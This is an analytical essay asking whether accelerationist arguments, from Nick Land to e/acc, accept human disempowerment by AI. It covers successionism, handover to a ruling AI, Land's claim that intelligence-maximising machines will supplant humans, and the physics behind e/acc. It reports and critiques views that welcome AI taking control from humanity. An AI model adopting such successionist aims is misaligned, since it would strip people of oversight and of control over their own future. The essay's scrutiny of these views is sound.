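# Do accelerationist arguments for rapid AI development accept human disempowerment?

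## What accelerationism is, and what it would mean to accept disempowerment

Accelerationism is a family of political and philosophical views in favor of speeding up technological and market change rather than restraining it. In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), it usually means calling for people to build more capable systems as fast as possible, without central control over who builds them. Critics say that anyone who calls for this has accepted that humanity will lose control of its future. Many accelerationists deny this and say that speed gives people more power over their own lives. Others say that AI should take over from human institutions, or from humans.

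The two sides often talk past each other, partly because "accelerationism" has meant several quite different things and partly because a person can "accept disempowerment" in more than one sense. Proof that someone accepts it in one sense may be no evidence that they accept it in another.

### Where the word comes from

In Roger Zelazny's 1967 science-fiction novel *Lord of Light*, revolutionaries called the Accelerationists want to lift their society to a higher level through technology. Homeland Security News Wire's *Accelerationism and the 'Post-Labor' Dystopia* credits the critical theorist Benjamin Noys with reviving the word in his 2010 book *The Persistence of the Negative*. Noys used it to criticize three French thinkers of the 1970s, Gilles Deleuze, Félix Guattari and Jean-François Lyotard, who on his reading wanted to push capitalism to its extreme. *Nowhere Fast*, a history of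 the term on the blog Xenogothic, dates the coinage slightly earlier, to bloggers of the late 2000s who were asking, around the 2008 crash, why capitalism's crises never seemed to produce a successor to it. The two dates are compatible if Noys's book brought into print a word already circulating online.

The name is therefore newer than much of what it now covers. Nick Land, the British philosopher mentioned most often, did the relevant writing in the 1990s. Land sees capitalism as a process that is building an artificial superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking), which will leave the human species behind. The philosopher Vincent Lê traces this view to an attack on human narcissism, in an essay that Science and Culture's *"Accelerating" Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026) discusses at length. In Lê's account, the argument is that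 people die, their values die with them, and they have no good reason to think reality revolves around them. How much later accelerationists owe to Land is disputed. *Nowhere Fast* describes the bloggers as reacting to the failure of 1990s theory more than continuing it.

Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published a left-wing accelerationist manifesto in 2013. They wanted to use the technology that capitalism had produced for egalitarian ends, with automation and a universal basic income freeing people from scarcity. People would still decide what the machines' work was for, which puts this view at the opposite end of accelerationism from Land's. Since the late 2010s, white supremacists have also used the word, to mean a strategy of worsening social conflict until society breaks down. That usage has no particular connection with AI.

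*Nowhere Fast* quotes a definition of accelerationism that Andy Beckett gave in the Guardian in 2017. Beckett wrote that accelerationists want technology and capitalism to go much faster, either because they think this is best for humanity or because they think there is no alternative. The distinction matters for the question of disempowerment, because someone who gives only the second reason might hate the outcome and still think nothing else is possible.

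Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the newest branch and the one most closely tied to AI. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates it to a May 2022 post by an account called Beff Jezos. Forbes later identified the account's owner as Guillaume Verdon. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good and overlaps heavily with the field of AI safety. Verdon and his co-founders argue for fast and decentralised AI development, partly on grounds drawn from physics. The label spread well beyond people who work on AI, attracting the investor Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, among others. An informal poll of e/acc supporters on Twitter split about evenly between left and right.

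None of this makes e/acc a continuation of Land's programme. Lê thinks that Land's ideas diverge radically from what now goes by the name. Verdon and another founder, who posts as Bayeslord, have said repeatedly that they support alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the aims that people intend it to pursue. Bayeslord was irritated enough to announce that he did not want to see one more tweet claiming otherwise. A critic who quotes Land on human extinction and then presents the bill to Verdon has skipped a step. (Verdon has written things of his own that give critics plenty to work with, but then those are the things to quote.)

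### Extinction, loss of control and disempowerment

Extinction means that no humans are left. Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of the ability to steer its own future. Extinction would also disempower humanity, but people could lose that ability and still live on for a very long time, perhaps in comfort.

Loss of control sits between the two and causes most of the confusion. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, describes it in *how do we solve the alignment problem*. AI agents behave in ways their makers did not want, nobody manages to correct them, and humans lose control of civilisation "permanently, involuntarily, maybe violently" and end up "sidelined, or dead". Disempowerment is broader than this involuntary loss, because it also covers people giving control away on purpose.

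Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that many people in San Francisco's AI scene regard a "handover", in which humanity survives but entrusts its direction to a benevolent AI, as one of the better outcomes. She cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI arrange the world as it saw fit, provided people had first satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. Nobody in this scenario loses control in Carlsmith's sense, but if the arrangement is permanent, humanity has disempowered itself. Teslo also finds handover in *AI 2040*, a proposal from prominent members of the AI safety community, who are not accelerationists. Wanting AI to arrive fast and being willing to let it rule are separate positions, and people hold either one without the other.

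The word "lasting" also matters, because people hand over decisions all the time to courts, pension funds and elected governments, and a democracy depends on their doing so. They stay in charge because they can take the decision back, or at least replace whoever made it.

Rule by a few people is a separate outcome from these. Dean Ball's *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture on where AI may take economic and political life, allows that a small number of people might come to hold extraordinary power over a disempowered mass, or that everyone might share the same fate. The first would be a catastrophe for nearly everybody, but some humans would still be in control, so the culprits and the remedy would be different. Evidence that AI concentrates wealth is therefore not in itself evidence that AI will control the wealthy too.

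### What AI might replace: the tax office, the minister, the taxpayer

A national tax office employs thousands of clerks who check returns, choose whom to audit and rule on objections. If AI took over all of these jobs, Parliament could still set the rates, a minister could still answer for mistakes, taxpayers could still appeal to a human judge, and voters could still throw the government out. AI would have replaced the institution, or at least its staff, but people would have kept the power to decide what it does.

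Now suppose that AI also sets the tax rates, hears the appeals and decides how to spend the money, and that no human body can overrule it. AI has then replaced the decision-makers, although the taxpayers are all still there and may even pay less. If there were no taxpayers, only AI systems trading with one another, AI would have replaced human beings.

People who say that AI should "replace government" could mean the first of these and horrify an audience that hears the second.

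Rudolf Laine, a writer on AI and society, has named the views that go with these cases. "Successionism" is the general view that AI should, or may rightly, take humanity's place, and Laine divides it into two kinds. Control successionism is the view that human decisions and judgements should not steer the future. Experiential successionism concerns who has experiences that matter. It is the view that a world containing only AIs, with no humans or other organic life, could have moral worth and might be better than ours.

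Laine condemns some forms of control successionism but finds the mildest entirely reasonable. The mildest form is a prediction that government may look very different once AI exists. Present institutions have their defects because they can only be built by organising people into bureaucracies. If AI systems could be proved incorruptible, a society might organise itself in ways that are not possible now. The automated tax office under parliament is an example of this mild form.

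Laine is less sure whether a human should remain at the top of the pyramid. Without at least one human mind checking the overall strategy, an automated system that adds up everyone's preferences might optimize for its own measure of success and drift from what people wanted. But human leaders have a mixed record, and concentrated power is dangerous in anyone's hands. He does reject the idea that humans fundamentally should not choose and judge, even about their own lives, and that AI systems acting of their own volition should do it for them.

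A person can hold one kind of successionism without the other. Someone who believes that only human happiness counts could still want AI to rule because it would make humans happier. That person would be a control successionist but not an experiential one. Someone else could believe that AI minds might one day matter as much as ours and still insist that people keep control of government. Even full experiential successionism is only a view about how good a certain world could be, and a person can hold it without believing that anyone should bring that world about over the objections of the people living in this one.

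The amount of work AI does is a poor guide to whether humans are still in control. *What Success Might Look Like* imagines Alice, who owns a company that an AI called SuperMind runs at a level far beyond her understanding. She still controls the company and its AI, and her society controls its own destiny. Ball describes a very similar company, where AI does the research, negotiates the contracts and allocates the capital. In his version, human involvement only slows the business down, so the managers give up control, and when firms everywhere do the same, humans forfeit their primacy over commerce. An outside observer might not be able to tell the two companies apart until the owner wanted something the AI advised against.

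Writers also disagree about what "successionism" means. *A case against successionism for galaxy brain gavin* uses it for the view that it would be acceptable for AI to destroy human civilisation, and adds a weaker version that accepts AI dominance without extinction, with Geoffrey Hinton's idea of a "maternal" AI as the example. Sigal Samuel, writing in Vox, defines successionists more narrowly as people who think that AI is humanity's rightful heir and that it would be wrong to hold it back. The philosopher Émile Torres, a persistent critic of Silicon Valley's plans for humanity, argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that such definitions are too narrow because they leave out people who oppose replacement by alien machines but want to upload their own minds and become posthuman. Torres counts this as ending humanity, while the people who want it would say that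 they had survived. They disagree about what counts as a human being, which no forecast about AI can settle.

### Endorsing, predicting, risking, and denying

An argument for fast AI can relate to disempowerment in at least four ways. A single writer may well combine several of them, for example by welcoming the end of the tax office, expecting the end of human government, and dreading human extinction.

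An accelerationist who says, "AI will govern better than we ever have, so we should give it the job for good," is endorsing human disempowerment, and their own words about what would be good prove it. Evidence that AI really will take over doesn't show endorsement, since people can wish for things that never happen. But the words are often unclear. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres 2026) records that when Elon Musk posted in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", many readers took him to be welcoming the replacement of humanity. Musk didn't say whether any humans would still exist in that future. Inferring endorsement from silence is weaker still. Ball thinks that the end of human primacy is a "silent consensus" in the technology industry, but the alignment researcher Jan Leike has flatly disowned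 it.

A second accelerationist says, "Machines will run everything by the end of the century, whatever you or I do about it." This is a prediction, and a person can predict an outcome without favouring it. Teslo met an employee of a large AI lab who expected permanent disempowerment but called it "not my preferred outcome". To show that someone like this accepts disempowerment, a critic needs to know whether they would stop it if they could. Some evidence suggests that not everyone at the labs would continue if given the choice. Teslo has said, in remarks reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, that some of the people building AI want an outside force to stop them and feel unable to stop on their own.

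Still, the employee is helping to make his forecast come true. If nobody can stop superintelligence now, as he claims, his work doesn't change whether it arrives, but if he is wrong, calling it "inevitable" only excuses his part in building it. Jan Kulveit warns of this in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, where he expects ideologies to spread that relieve people's distress about AI by presenting humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. Testing this version of the charge means finding out whether AI development can be steered, which the employee's beliefs and motives can't show.

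The third speaker is a gambler, who says, "We might lose control for ever, but the cures are worth the chance." She does not want disempowerment and may not expect it, but she accepts some chance of it in exchange for the cures. To judge her position, we need to know how likely she thinks disempowerment is and what she would give up to avoid it. Teslo reports that many people in San Francisco put the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more. If someone holds that figure and argues for going faster, it seems fair to say they accept the risk, unless they also believe that going slower would leave it as high or raise it. A person's estimate for disempowerment could be much higher than for extinction, but few people seem to state one.

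The last speaker denies that his proposal would disempower people. "AI will put power in everyone's hands," he says, "so let's scrap the rule that a human official has to sign off on automated decisions." He may be completely sincere, and quoting him doesn't show that he accepts disempowerment. A critic needs evidence that scrapping the rule would make it harder for people to take back control of decisions, and harder than under the realistic alternatives, since a slower policy could also leave most people without a say. The same applies to the founders of e/acc, who say they support alignment, at least where they claim that people will come out ahead.

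If the critic has that evidence, it shows that the policy is dangerous, but not that the speaker accepts the danger, because he doesn't believe in it. If he hears the evidence out, has no answer to it and still wants to scrap the rule, then he does accept the danger, and he is gambling too.

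## Nick Land: capital as an intelligence that outgrows human institutions

Nick Land comes closer than any other accelerationist to saying outright that humans should lose control of the future. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) nevertheless calls him the movement's sharpest thinker and looks for a reply to him that does not give up on human agency. Such a reply has to address his claim about how markets and machines work, which could be true even if his enthusiasm for the result is repellent.

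Land, born in Britain in 1962, taught philosophy at the University of Warwick. In 1995 he and Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit there, a collective that mixed philosophy with fiction, cyberculture and the occult. According to Vincent Lê's Aeon essay *The no-human future* (2026), Land resigned in the late 1990s, suffered a kind of breakdown, moved to Shanghai and re-emerged as a leading figure of "neo-reaction", an online movement hostile to democracy. The relevant early texts, "Machinic Desire" (1993) and "Meltdown" (1995), are dense and half-fictional. The later ones, including "The Dark Enlightenment" (2012) and "Teleoplexy" (2014), are closer to ordinary argument.

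### From prices to machine intelligence

Land's argument starts with how prices work. When frost ruins a coffee harvest in Brazil, the price rises, and a roaster in Naples buys less or changes the blend without ever hearing about the frost. No planner decides who should drink less coffee. Friedrich Hayek and other economists had long described prices as a way of using knowledge that no single person holds. Land goes further and treats this as a kind of thinking. In "Machinic Desire", collected in *Fanged Noumena* (2011), he calls markets the "immanent intelligence" of the productive system and compares removing them from an economy to removing a worker's cortex. In "Meltdown", he mocks philosophers for loving top-down solutions "that always screw up viciously".

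In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land (2017) describes modern history as a positive feedback loop in which commerce and industry stimulate each other. In positive feedback, a change produces more change in the same direction, whereas negative feedback counteracts change, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a room that gets too warm. For example, faster computer chips run better design software, engineers use the software to design faster chips, and sales of those chips pay for the next factory. The whole can keep growing without anyone intending it. Land concludes that the loop has no purpose beyond its own growth, and that mankind is its "temporary host, not its master".

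Whether such a loop grows without limit depends on how large each gain is relative to the one before, which Land does not specify. Positive feedback can level off. If a 10 per cent improvement in chips leads to a further 5 per cent, then another 2.5, and so on, the gains add up to about 20 per cent. If every gain led to a slightly larger one, the total would have no limit. Two centuries of industrial growth suggest that the loop has not levelled off so far, but that growth also drew on more workers, engineers and fuel in each generation, so it is weak evidence that the loop could keep going without people.

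Land then argues that institutions cannot keep up. Deliberation takes time, and he thinks the time available is shrinking, so a public conversation about acceleration begins "just in time to be too late". For example, a parliament might need three years to pass a law about a product that its makers replace every six months. If it tries to slow the product's development instead, competition can defeat the effort without anyone conspiring against parliament. Investors move their money to the country next door, the cautious country grows relatively poorer and weaker, and faster countries set the terms.

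As a general rule, this step has a poor historical record. In 1833 Britain barred most textile mills from employing children under nine, despite objections that foreign rivals would benefit. Britain was still the leading industrial country decades later, and its rivals passed similar laws. An institution can slow down one part of the loop and survive if it loses little by doing so, or if other countries copy it. Land needs the stronger claim that AI will make every such restriction too great a disadvantage to keep. He asserts this more than he argues for it, though he may be right, since a much more capable machine could be worth far more to a country than young children's labour was.

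In the last step, humans lose control of the loop. "Machinic Desire" borrows an analogy from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who took it from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith. Cairns-Smith hypothesized that the first things on Earth to copy themselves were crystals in clay. Carbon molecules formed with the crystals' help, gradually took over the copying, and eventually no longer needed the clay; we descend from those molecules. Moravec thought machines were now taking over from us in a similar way. Cairns-Smith's idea remains a minority view of how life began, and clay, unlike people, could not notice that it was being replaced. Still, the analogy explains why Land's argument does not require a war between humans and machines. People build each new machine because it is useful to them, and they may never reach a point where the next one would not be useful.

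On Land's account, people could also lose control of the world economy while still owning every share in it. In the 1993 essay he writes that ownership, spread over huge numbers of anonymous holders, has become as "vacuously nominal" as democratic sovereignty. A teacher whose pension fund holds small stakes in two thousand companies, for example, owns capital without steering any of it.

Land describes what looks to us like the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by artificial intelligence. Epoch Magazine explains his later term "Capital-AI" in a similar way, as something that does not fully exist yet but already selects the paths by which it will emerge. Taken literally, this requires causes that come after their effects, and nothing in the argument about markets gives us a reason to believe in those. A more sober version is that investors pay today for what they expect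 a company to earn in ten years, so a widespread expectation of machine intelligence draws money and talent toward building it. In "Teleoplexy", Land imagines a price system that moves capital into machines that improve themselves, and so speeds up its own development. But expectations can do this without the future causing anything, and they can also be wrong, as when British investors in the 1840s put money into railway lines that nobody ever built.

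### The human security system, and democracy as a brake

Land calls what resists the loop the "human security system". He takes the idea from Freud, who pictured the simplest organism as a blob with a protective skin that lets in a little of the outside world and keeps out the rest. Land calls this organism "a little security system", a miniature city-state, and finds the same design in the family, in political communities and in any culture that tries to reproduce itself unchanged. All of them guard a boundary and correct drift, like the thermostat. Capital gets past these defences because people want what it sells. Land models this on addiction, an artificial desire that comes from outside and reorganises the person who has it.

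Blaze Media sums up accelerationism as a way to burn off the controls of this system so that a superior AI can take its rightful place in evolution. People need some boundaries to want or decide anything, though this summary makes removing them sound like liberation. Land recognizes that a community unable to refuse anything would have no say in what became of it, and this doesn't bother him.

By 2012 Land had narrowed his target to democracy. La Verità's *Per salvare l’Occidente, Nick Land vuole rendere realtà la fantascienza* describes his argument in "The Dark Enlightenment" that democracy is an egalitarian ideology that depends on a growing state. In his view, the state's redistribution of wealth creates dependence and shields people and places from the creative destruction that capitalism needs to speed up. *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, a 2026 profile, gives the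 historical version of the argument, in which politics since the Enlightenment has constantly transferred resources from the productive to the unproductive. Land contrasts decaying American city centres with Shanghai, Taipei, Hong Kong and Singapore, which he regards as accelerators.

Taipei is an awkward choice because Taiwan has elected its presidents directly since 1996 and runs national health insurance, and its factories make most of the world's most advanced chips. Singapore is not a liberal democracy, but its government owns most of the land and has large stakes in several of the country's biggest companies. If these are the accelerators, neither elections nor an active state necessarily stops the loop.

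Land's complaints about political restraint also suggest that it works. La Verità reports that he thinks acceleration is always at risk of sinking into "demosclerosis", and that he sketches several futures for humanity, only one of which is a technological singularity led by China. In a passage from his first book, which roselyddon quotes in *notes towards an accelerationist theology*, he had already conceded that capitalism has never existed as a finished system, because political intervention has always restrained competition. If voters can stall the process for decades, they have a good deal of power over it. Taking that power away from them would be something people did to other people, and Land could not attribute it to an impersonal historical process.

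### Would a self-improving mind value only intelligence?

The loop could still end well for us if the machines shared our goals. Many alignment researchers think this is possible because they accept the orthogonality thesis, set out by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence could pursue human flourishing, or it could pursue making paperclips. People usually cite the thesis as a reason to worry, since it implies that intelligence alone won't make a machine kind, but it also leaves room for a very intelligent machine that is kind, if somebody works out how to build one.

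Land rejects the thesis. In blog posts from 2013 and 2014, he starts from a premise his opponents accept, that a machine with almost any final goal will usually do better at it by surviving, gathering resources and getting smarter. Land claims that these subsidiary goals are ultimately the only real ones. He says that whatever living things now want for its own sake began as a means to something else. He argues that a machine that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent will beat one that spends its effort on paperclips, so minds that value intelligence for its own sake will dominate the future.

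Land makes the same case by changing a thought experiment that alignment researchers often use. In their version, Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't now want people to die, and a superintelligence would protect its goals for the same reason. Land's pill would instead make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but might also lead him to revise his values in ways he can't foresee without taking it. Land thinks a Gandhi who refuses this pill trusts something else more than thought as a guide to what is right. He calls the drive to take the pill the "Will-to-Think". According to *Book Review Xenosystems*, which discusses a collection of these posts, he regards the alternative as intentional stupidity, which would probably lose in a fight.

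A good reply to Land is that a machine built to make paperclips could also pursue intelligence. If getting smarter is the way to win, it can spend a thousand years getting smarter and make its paperclips once it has no rivals left. Its goal rules out only those changes to itself that would make it stop caring about paperclips, and it might find other ways to get most of their benefits. So it is far from clear that a machine that values intelligence for its own sake has an advantage. Even if it did, the orthogonality thesis would stand, because it concerns which minds are possible, not which would survive a contest. Someone might also impose rules on the contest, or an early winner might end it.

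Human evolution gives Land some support, because it shows that goals do drift. Natural selection gave our ancestors appetites and curiosity because these helped them have children, and their descendants now use contraception and study dead languages. But human goals have drifted toward football, opera and sugar as well as mathematics, and very few people want intelligence above everything else.

Humans would not regain any power if Land were right in this dispute. A mind that values only intelligence has no more reason to keep humans in charge than one that values only paperclips. His argument would show that nobody can align a superintelligence for long, because any human aim we gave it would put it at a competitive disadvantage. Anyone who believed that and wanted people to keep running their own affairs would have a very good reason not to build one.

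### Noys, Brassier, and the left accelerationists

Benjamin Noys, whose 2010 book gave accelerationism its name, doubts the picture of capitalism that Land starts from. In a passage Alex Williams quotes in e-flux, Noys says accelerationists want to crash through capitalism's barriers by turning capitalism against itself. In *Malign Velocities*, he objects that they mistake capitalism's image of itself for how it works. Advertisers and investors describe a frictionless machine that remakes the world every few years. Actual capitalism relies on warehouse staff and bank bailouts, and goes through long periods when little changes.

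According to La Verità, Land blamed Western stagnation on Keynesian economic policy in a series of posts in 2011. He thought the policy had removed capitalism's ability to destroy and renew. Governments do keep failing firms alive, but they have also paid for much of the acceleration. The US Defense Department financed the network that grew into the internet, and American missile and moon programmes bought most of the early integrated circuits.

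If the answer treats growth as proof that the loop is running and stagnation as proof that someone has applied the brake, no economic history could count against the theory. Reza Negarestani restated the theory in *Drafting the Inhuman*, including the claim that capitalism's defences against its own meltdown are bound to fail. In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), a deliberately impolite attack on Land, he complains of a position that "immunizes itself against reasons".

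Ray Brassier, who edited Land's *Fanged Noumena* with Robin Mackay, criticised Land in a 2010 talk by asking, in effect, who is supposed to do the accelerating. Land maintains that the process does not need human agents, but he also urges his readers to push it further, which is pointless if he is right that it does not need them. Land also prized the intensity of the process, but nobody could experience that intensity once the process had eliminated everyone who can feel anything.

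Land can reply that his argument never required anyone to want the outcome. This defends his prediction but leaves nobody to follow his recommendation. Brassier also warned that people who give up on strategy soon end up serving someone who has one. An early essay of Land's contains a mock airline announcement that thanks passengers for flying with "transnational commodification" and asks if anyone on board can "impersonate a pilot". Brassier's warning gives those passengers a reason to check who is flying the plane.

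Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams also want technology to speed up, but they don't think capital speeds it up. In their 2013 manifesto, they accuse Land of confusing speed with acceleration. They say capitalism moves fast within fixed limits, producing slightly better gadgets while more ambitious inventions go unbuilt. Their example of deliberate steering is Cybersyn, the telex network that Salvador Allende's government in Chile used in the early 1970s to coordinate nationalised factories. Officials used it to route supplies during a truck owners' strike in 1972. The 1973 coup ended the project before anyone could learn whether it would have worked in normal times.

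Land answers that their distinction between capitalism and technological acceleration is artificial, because anything that consistently feeds acceleration is capital "by essence". This settles the dispute by definition. If voters controlled a public laboratory that built better machines every year, Land would have to call the laboratory capital, and his theory would then be compatible with people deciding what the machines are for. He would do better to argue that such a laboratory would fall behind its private rivals. His only support for that claim is his remark that left-accelerationism had turned back into traditional socialist politics by 2017, but the fortunes of a small movement are not evidence of how a public laboratory would perform.

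### Scott Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch"

"Meditations on Moloch" (2014) gives the most persuasive account of what is frightening in Land's diagnosis, though its author, Scott Alexander, hates Land's conclusion. Alexander uses the name Moloch, from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, for competition that makes everyone sacrifice what they care about. In one of his examples, a lake has a thousand fish farms, each making $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so all the waste together wipes out all the profit. If every farm runs a filter that costs $300 a month, the pollution stops and each farm makes $700. Then a farmer called Steve turns his filter off. He makes $999 and the others make $699. Each of them now has the same reason to turn off their filter, and if they all do, they all end up with nothing, even though nobody wanted this or made a stupid decision.

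Alexander thinks races like this have stayed bearable for four reasons: there have been spare resources, bodies have limits (even a slave owner has to let people eat and sleep), firms have had to please human customers, and people have made laws and agreements to hold each other back. Technology can weaken the limits set by bodies and the need to please human customers. If machines that never sleep did the work and bought from one another, an economy could keep growing after everything people value had gone from it. Land could accept nearly all of this argument.

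Alexander and Land disagree about what to do. Alexander wants to defeat Moloch rather than let competition determine our future, and he thinks this will take a stronger force, a superintelligence with human values that watches over the world like a gardener. But this gardener closely resembles the godlike AI in the handover Teslo describes, and a permanent one would also disempower people, though it would treat them much more kindly. The fish farmers could do something more modest and hire an inspector. Land's argument holds only if inspectors fail everywhere in the long run. Whether they would fail with AI depends on how many firms and governments have to agree and how easily they can catch a cheat, and we can't learn either from the fish farm example.

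### Unconditional accelerationism

Some of Land's younger readers avoid Brassier's objection by dropping the recommendation. Unconditional accelerationism, or u/acc, was circulating on social media by 2017, when Land wrote that the torch had passed to it. *U/Acc Primer* admits that u/acc's observations are not that different from those of accelerationism in general. The difference is its view that no political programme, left or right, can direct acceleration as a whole. Its adherents call their stance "anti-praxis".

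In *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism*, Xenogothic rejects the common view that unconditional accelerationism means doing nothing, objecting that "Do nothing" is Land's line and that nobody would need such a pretentious term for inactivity. Xenogothic prefers Gilles Deleuze's phrase "make yourself worthy of the process". On this reading, adherents can write, organise and build as much as anyone else, as long as they don't imagine that this lets them control the whole process.

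u/acc goes beyond predicting disempowerment, because "make yourself worthy" is advice. It concerns how people should meet what is coming, not whether they should allow it. Also, the fact that no one can steer a whole process doesn't show that no one can stop particular parts of it. Nobody directs the English language as a whole, yet schools standardise its spelling, and governments have driven other languages close to extinction. Objecting to a given AI system would be pointless only if people couldn't stop even particular developments.

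Land himself has a weaker claim to the defence of only forecasting, because he also calls for the process to go further. In "Machinic Desire" he writes that machinic revolution "must" go in the opposite direction to socialist regulation, toward ever freer markets in the processes that are tearing society apart. In 2017 he said that the point of analysing capitalism is "to do more of it".

### What Land accepts, early and late

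Effective accelerationists adopted some of Land's vocabulary, including "techno-capital", but reversed its meaning. Lê quotes Marc Andreessen's manifesto, in which the techno-capital machine "works for us" and may be the most pro-human thing there is. Lê describes e/acc as a faith that invention and competition can solve any problem people have. Land does not share that interest in people's problems. If mankind is only a temporary host, as Land predicts, Andreessen's reassurance is false, so critics can fairly ask Andreessen why the machine would keep working for us.

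In the 1990s, Land predicted human disempowerment and endorsed it. According to Lê, around 1988 Land saw a revolt against capitalism as the best way to cure thought of its human self-importance, but by 1993 he had started to think that capitalism's own technology would do this better. Science and Culture quotes Lê's judgement that Land's line "nothing human makes it out of the near-future" expresses joy, and that all we can contribute to such a future is to get out of the way. Compact's *The Dialectic of Dark Enlightenment* likewise finds that accelerationism celebrates humanity's extinction and seeks to hasten it.

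In Rudolf Laine's terms, this makes Land a control successionist. He fits the experiential kind less well, because he values the prospect of machines knowing reality without human illusions and shows little interest in whether they would enjoy it.

His defenders could say that these texts are half-fictions, written while he was taking a lot of amphetamines. Rios (2025), in *Nick Land for A Queer Accelerationism!*, notes that Land now assigns part of this work to "another life", and sees a break between the early and later writing, mainly in what each expects to arrive from the future. But Land has not retracted his early endorsement, so this does not excuse him from it.

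Land's later texts don't retract this view, though they are less confident about the outcome. In "The Dark Enlightenment" he openly wants to get rid of democracy, and he treats stagnation as a real possibility. His opposition to democracy supports rule by a few people, which falls short of disempowering humanity. The 2017 essay goes further and supports that too, describing a process that uses mankind only as a temporary host. Land imagines people who finally notice this and say that they have to do something, and he reports that accelerationism, in the colder variants that win out, "tends to laugh" at them. Someone who foresaw the loss of human control but wanted to prevent it would answer them differently.

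## Effective accelerationism and its argument from physics

Guillaume Verdon took from Land the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and he looked for its foundations in thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work. He trained as a physicist and worked on quantum computing at Google before founding Extropic, which designs computer chips. In Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a July 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, he recalled that he and Bayeslord wrote down the movement's principles in his last two weeks of free time before Extropic started. They published them in July 2022 as *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

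### From heat to capitalism

The notes rely on two terms from physics. Free energy is energy that can still do work, like the energy in petrol or sunlight. Entropy measures, roughly, how far energy has spread out into forms that can't, like the lukewarm air behind a fridge. The notes are a loose series of bullet points, and the argument in them comes to this:

1. Matter that receives energy from outside tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more of that energy and uses it to preserve and copy its own arrangement. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
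2. Futures in which matter has become better at capturing free energy and turning it into entropy are therefore exponentially more likely.
3. Life is a product of this tendency, and evolution is a special case of it.
4. Intelligence is a faster kind of adaptation, and consciousness appears once intelligence passes some threshold of scale.
5. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" made of many agents. Under capitalism they compete, and resources flow to the ones that are useful to civilisation as a whole, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
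6. No central authority can predict or control such a system, and authorities that try will suppress the variety it needs in order to adapt.
7. People should therefore help the process along and follow the "will of the universe" toward larger and smarter civilisations that capture more free energy.
8. Most free energy lies beyond the Earth, so intelligence should free itself from biology in order to reach it.

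Verdon and Bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". A substrate is whatever a mind runs on, such as neurons or silicon. They contrast their view with transhumanism, which starts from the human form and tries to improve it. Verdon counts himself a post-humanist, and the notes recommend working directly on technology that would move consciousness out of biology. The notes don't call for anyone's death, and a generous reader could take "no particular allegiance" to mean that uploaded and unmodified people are equally welcome. But the phrase also suggests not much minding whether biological or non-biological life prevails.

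### What the physics supports

The physical part of the argument goes back to a relation that Gavin Crooks published in 1999. Imagine a film that shows every atom in some system, and then imagine the same film running backwards. Crooks compared the chances of the two:

P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(Q/kT)

P(forward) is the probability that the system, starting from its first state, moves exactly as the film shows. P(backward) is the probability that it retraces that motion if someone reverses every velocity at the end. Q is the heat the system releases to its surroundings, T is their temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy.

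*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a critical essay on the physics behind e/acc, illustrates the relation with billiards. On a table without friction, Q is zero and the motion is equally likely to run forwards or backwards. On a real table, a 170-gram ball that rolls at two metres per second and comes to a stop releases about a third of a joule of heat. The exponent is then around 8 followed by 19 zeros, so nobody will ever see the cloth return that heat and send the ball back to the cue.

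In 2013 England used this relation to work out the least heat that a self-copying thing must give off. Let A be a broad description such as "one bacterium and some food", which countless arrangements of atoms would fit, and let B be "two bacteria". England's bound is

⟨Q⟩/kT + ΔS ≥ ln [P(A→B) / P(B→A)]

where ⟨Q⟩ is the average heat given off and ΔS is the change in the system's own entropy, in units of k. The left side is the total entropy produced. The right side is large when the change happens easily and almost never undoes itself. If a change is a million times likelier than its reversal, it has to produce at least 14 units of entropy, because the natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8.

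This is a minimum, and it doesn't follow that systems that dissipate more energy are more likely to exist. For example, an old fridge that wastes twice as much electricity as a new one is no more likely to stay in use because of it.

The notes' claim that the universe "exponentially favors" certain futures appears to take its exponential from Crooks. But his exponential compares a process with its own reversal. To compare two different futures, B and C, we have to divide one relation by another:

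P(to B) / P(to C) = [P(back from B) / P(back from C)] × e^((Q_B − Q_C)/kT)

Suppose the route to B gives off 10 kT more heat than the route to C. The last factor alone would make B about 22,000 times as likely as C. But B may lie behind a barrier that is hard to cross in either direction. If this makes the way back from B a trillion times less likely than the way back from C, C is about 45 million times as likely as B, even though the route to C gives off less heat.

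The notes draw on later work in which England and his colleagues extended this comparison to broad outcomes. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* accepts their derivation and identifies four terms in the result. An outcome is more likely if it is close to thermal equilibrium, if the way back from it is comparatively easy, and if the routes to it dissipate a lot of energy on average and do so consistently. Greater dissipation therefore makes an outcome more likely when the other three terms are equal, but nobody can calculate those terms for anything as complicated as a planet.

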